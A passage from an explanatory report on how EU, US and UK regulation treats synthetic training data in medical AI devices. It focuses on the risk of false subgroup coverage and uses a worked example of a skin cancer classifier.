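Missing demographic data are harder to work around, because auditors cannot count a group that the hospital did not record. Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, cites an evaluation of 23 public chest X-ray datasets in which race or ethnicity was available for only 17% of participants. (The figure may instead be the share of datasets that included this information, since four of 23 is also 17%.) A classifier could estimate the missing values, but it would raise the same doubts as the race classifiers for synthetic X-rays.

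Leaving out incomplete records can also distort an audit. Drenkow and colleagues excluded every image that lacked any of the attributes. If each of seven attributes were missing for 10% of patients, independently of the others, only 48% of the images would remain (0.9^7). The patients with missing entries may be the ones a hospital knows least about, such as people who arrived as emergencies or did not speak the local language. An audit of only the complete records would then overstate how well the dataset covers them.

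## What regulators require and what remains voluntary

The EU, the US and the UK require by law that makers of medical devices show their devices are safe and work, but none of the three requires developers to publish how many real patients their synthetic data came from. Most official documents about synthetic data are guidance, which a company can depart from if it satisfies the law in another way, and some are still drafts.

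### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its main data rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Article 10 sets these conditions for the data that developers use to train, tune and test such systems:

- The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
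- They must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people the system will assess.
- They must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.
- Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and reduce them.
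- Developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

Article 10 makes no exception for synthetic data, so a training set with false coverage should fail its conditions. But it sets no minimum number of patients and does not require developers to count real and synthetic samples separately. A developer who counts them together could believe in good faith that the data are representative.

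The Act does not require test data to come from real patients either. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on sale. A test set from the generator that made the training images would hardly be independent, but the definition does not exclude synthetic data from another source.

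Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, how the developer obtained and labelled them, and the system's accuracy for particular groups. A generator is part of the data's origin, so developers should have to describe it. However, Annex IV does not mention synthetic data, and a general description could omit the number of real patients in each subgroup.

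The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, left these data conditions in place. It lets small and mid-sized companies document their systems on a simplified form, which the European Commission must design. If the form includes a line for the number of real patients in each subgroup, it could expose false coverage better than the full Annex does.

The documentation is not public, and for most AI medical devices its main reader before sale is a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. Under Annex VII, a notified body can also inspect the training and test data when its work requires this, and it can demand further tests. This is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory dataset audit, but nothing requires the inspectors to count the patients in the data.

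The Act also requires companies that supply image or text generators to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Suppliers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If these marks survive resizing and other processing, they could help an auditor separate synthetic images from real ones, but they do not show how many patients the generator's training data came from.

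### When developers may use sensitive data

A developer usually needs to know patients' ethnicity to check whether a classifier works equally well for different ethnic groups, but EU law treats ethnicity as sensitive data. Article 4a of the AI Act permits developers of high-risk systems to use such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that they could not do this effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". Developers must also secure the sensitive data, delete them afterwards and record why other data would not have been enough.

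This rule used to be part of Article 10. The Omnibus moved it and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use high-risk systems. It already applies, while the rest of the data rules take effect much later. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards. The final text includes both limits.

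The condition in Article 4a could encourage false coverage if developers apply it carelessly. A company might generate 5,000 patients from an under-represented group, conclude that synthetic data are sufficient, and never test its classifier on real members of the group. The word "effectively" should prevent this, but developers may have to use real patients' data, as CompDiff did, to find out whether synthetic patients reveal a bias. Article 4a includes no way to find this out without first using the sensitive data.

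### Which dates apply to medical devices

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias | Already applies |
| Data and documentation duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

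The main duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for products (Baker McKenzie, *Medical device AI in limbo*, 2026). The EU postponed them through the Omnibus because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The 2028 date applies to a medical device if it needs a notified body's approval. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that some devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, may fall outside the high-risk rules. A skin cancer classifier would be covered, because the current device rules place software that informs diagnosis in Class IIa or higher.

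If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 10, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early. It could also discourage them from retraining a classifier on data from more real patients, if retraining counts as a significant change.

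The duties for medical devices may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit parts of the AI Act in those areas, including Article 10. Such a limit would be hard to justify for training data if Baker McKenzie is right that the Act addresses data quality and bias more explicitly than the device regulations do. But the law firm also thinks the device regulations, with targeted guidance, could have handled many concerns about AI.

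The Commission had proposed a broader exemption in December 2025, as part of the revision of device law described in the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that EU lawmakers declined in May 2026 to include that exemption in the Omnibus, so medical devices remain under the AI Act.

Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation applies without the AI Act's data duties. It requires clinical evidence, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. It defines clinical data as information from the use of a device, so results on synthetic images alone would not normally qualify. A maker who relies on non-clinical tests must justify doing so. The regulation therefore addresses false coverage mainly by requiring evidence of a device's performance on patients.

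### The US: binding standards and draft guidance

To sell a new AI device that needs authorisation in the US, a company must generally show either that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market or that there is reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. These standards are binding, but they do not specify what share of the training data must be real.

The FDA gives more detailed advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025. It recommends, with no exception for synthetic data, that developers address representativeness when they collect data for development, testing and monitoring, and that they evaluate performance across subgroups of the intended patients.

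The draft refers readers to an FDA glossary that defines synthetic data as artificially created. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) adopts that definition but found that researchers use the word "synthetic" inconsistently. For example, a "synthetic control arm" in a clinical trial often consists of real patients from earlier trials or hospital records. A company that writes only "synthetic data" in its documents may therefore leave a reader unsure whether the patients existed.

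"Validation" is ambiguous too. AI developers often use it to mean tuning a model during development, whereas the FDA uses it to mean confirming that a finished device meets the needs of its intended use. The FDA asks companies not to use the word for tuning in their submissions. A classifier "validated" on real images in the developers' sense may never have been independently tested on real patients.

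The evidence the FDA needs varies by AI device, and its reviewers can request more. It does not set a single number of real patients for all devices. Its binding quality rules required companies to validate many devices under "actual or simulated use conditions". In February 2026, the international standard ISO 13485 replaced most of those rules. The FDA generally does not check compliance with its quality rules when it reviews a claim of substantial equivalence, so the performance results in the submission matter more.

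The FDA planned to finalize the draft in fiscal year 2026, but only "as resources permit", according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May. The FDA may have issued a final version since then, but that would also be non-binding.

The FDA has finalised a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under such a plan, a company describes in advance how it intends to modify a device, and once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it could replace synthetic images of dark skin with real ones as hospitals collect them.

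### The UK: questions for manufacturers

*Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains that the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are the binding law in Great Britain. The MHRA also convened a working group on synthetic data with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's advice and states that it is not official MHRA guidance. The advice covers tables of patient data but not images or free text.

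For training, Reich and colleagues accept synthetic data as a way to compensate for missing or under-represented subgroups. They ask manufacturers whether the source data represent the intended patients, whether the generator might amplify bias, and whether it drew on information beyond the training dataset. They also ask how manufacturers prevent clinically implausible data and whether experts have reviewed the results. Manufacturers don't have to answer these questions, although they come closer to detecting false coverage than Article 10 does.

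The group distinguishes four levels of reliance on synthetic data. At the lowest, a manufacturer adds synthetic data to an already large real dataset. At the highest, it relies mainly on synthetic data, without additional real evidence or expert adjustments. Manufacturers should generally rely less on synthetic data for riskier devices, and in most cases the evidence should not be purely synthetic.

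Reich and colleagues call testing on unseen real data the gold standard for validation, but say regulators may accept a synthetic test set if the manufacturer justifies it. Synthetic cases can help simulate rare emergencies, but they can also repeat the gaps in the training data, so the group asks whether the datasets are independent enough of each other.

The group puts fidelity ahead of privacy techniques such as differential privacy. It recommends protecting patients by restricting access to the data, which should help preserve the features of rare patients. The group rightly treats representativeness as a separate principle, because fidelity does not ensure it.

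Official guidance on synthetic data may come from the AI Airlock, a pilot in which companies work through regulatory problems with the MHRA. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* covers a Philips project on generating and validating synthetic data. The agency's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announces £1.2 million a year for the programme until 2029, partly to turn its lessons into guidance. The trade association ABHI (2026) considers existing UK device law sufficient for AI "at this point".

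### A skin cancer classifier trained on 75% synthetic images

Suppose a company trains a skin cancer classifier on 10,000 images, of which 7,500 are synthetic. Google DeepMind's researchers got their best skin results with the same proportion. The company intends the classifier for patients of every skin type:

| Skin type | Real images | Synthetic images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV | 2,400 | 2,600 | 5,000 |
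| V–VI | 100, from 40 patients | 4,900 | 5,000 |

In the EU today, the company would need a notified body's certificate and clinical evidence covering the patients named in the intended use. If it first sold the classifier after 2 August 2028, it would also have to describe where all 10,000 images came from, examine them for bias and document the classifier's accuracy for relevant groups. The company would struggle to show that 40 patients sufficiently represent everyone with dark skin. It could collect more real images or limit the intended use to skin types for which it has evidence.

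In the US, the company would have to show substantial equivalence or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends reporting results separately for subgroups of the intended patients, so the company should expect questions about dark skin even if its average accuracy is high. The 75% figure alone would not determine the outcome.

In Great Britain, the company would have to meet the device regulations and monitor the classifier after sale. The working group's report does not cover images, but the company could apply its questions by analogy. The classifier would probably fall at the third of the four levels, where a manufacturer generates extra data because real data are limited. It would move towards the fourth if the company also tested it mainly on synthetic images.

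In all three places, the most persuasive evidence would be a test on enough real patients with dark skin. Twenty melanomas on dark skin would again be too few for a precise result. If the test included 200 and the classifier found 170 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 89%. None of the general laws described here sets a minimum size for such a subgroup.

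### Binding and voluntary checks compared

| Check | General binding duty | Examples of non-binding advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or performance evidence for the finished device | Device law in all three jurisdictions | Reich and colleagues recommend unseen real data |
| Examining training data for bias and gaps | EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | FDA draft, Reich and colleagues |
| Describing where the data came from | EU, from the same dates | Reich and colleagues |
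| Documenting performance for particular groups | EU, from the same dates | FDA draft |
| Expert review of synthetic samples | None | Reich and colleagues |
| Counting real and synthetic patients by subgroup | None | Koul and colleagues recommend disclosing both numbers |

(The EU dates apply to high-risk systems. The order against IntelliVision also requires separate counts of people and images, but only for that company's tests.)

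The last row supports the complaint that disclosure duties are too weak to reveal false coverage. The company in the example could describe its generator accurately and report 5,000 images of dark skin without mentioning the 40 patients. A notified body could learn the number by asking for it, but a hospital that buys the classifier has no such power.

One reply is that regulators should judge the finished device, whatever its training data. A classifier that performs well on many real patients with dark skin is useful even if most of its training images were synthetic. This argument works well for groups with plenty of test patients, but it is much weaker for rare groups, which seldom supply enough patients for a reliable test. Patient counts are therefore most informative for rare groups.

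Others worry that stricter duties would deter useful augmentation. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry trade association MedTech Europe, argues for a single procedure under the device regulations. It objects to overlapping laws, but adding patient counts to existing documents would not create another procedure. Clearer expectations might even encourage companies to use synthetic data. Yalic's *Synthetic Data in Healthcare* lists legal uncertainty and unsettled benchmarking standards among the gaps to close, and recommends shared benchmarks for assessing the data.

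Some stricter rules could do harm, though. A cap of two synthetic images per real one would have ruled out the mixture that worked best in Google DeepMind's skin experiment. A requirement to test every classifier on 200 melanomas from each skin type could delay a useful tool for years, because melanoma is rare on dark skin.

Reich and colleagues suggest regulators may accept some gaps in evidence before sale if the manufacturer fills them afterwards. For the skin classifier, a regulator could require the company to tell doctors that only 40 patients with dark skin contributed to the training data, and to report results for such patients as they come in. Doctors would then know when to rely on the classifier less, but the first patients with dark skin to be assessed with it would still bear more of the risk.
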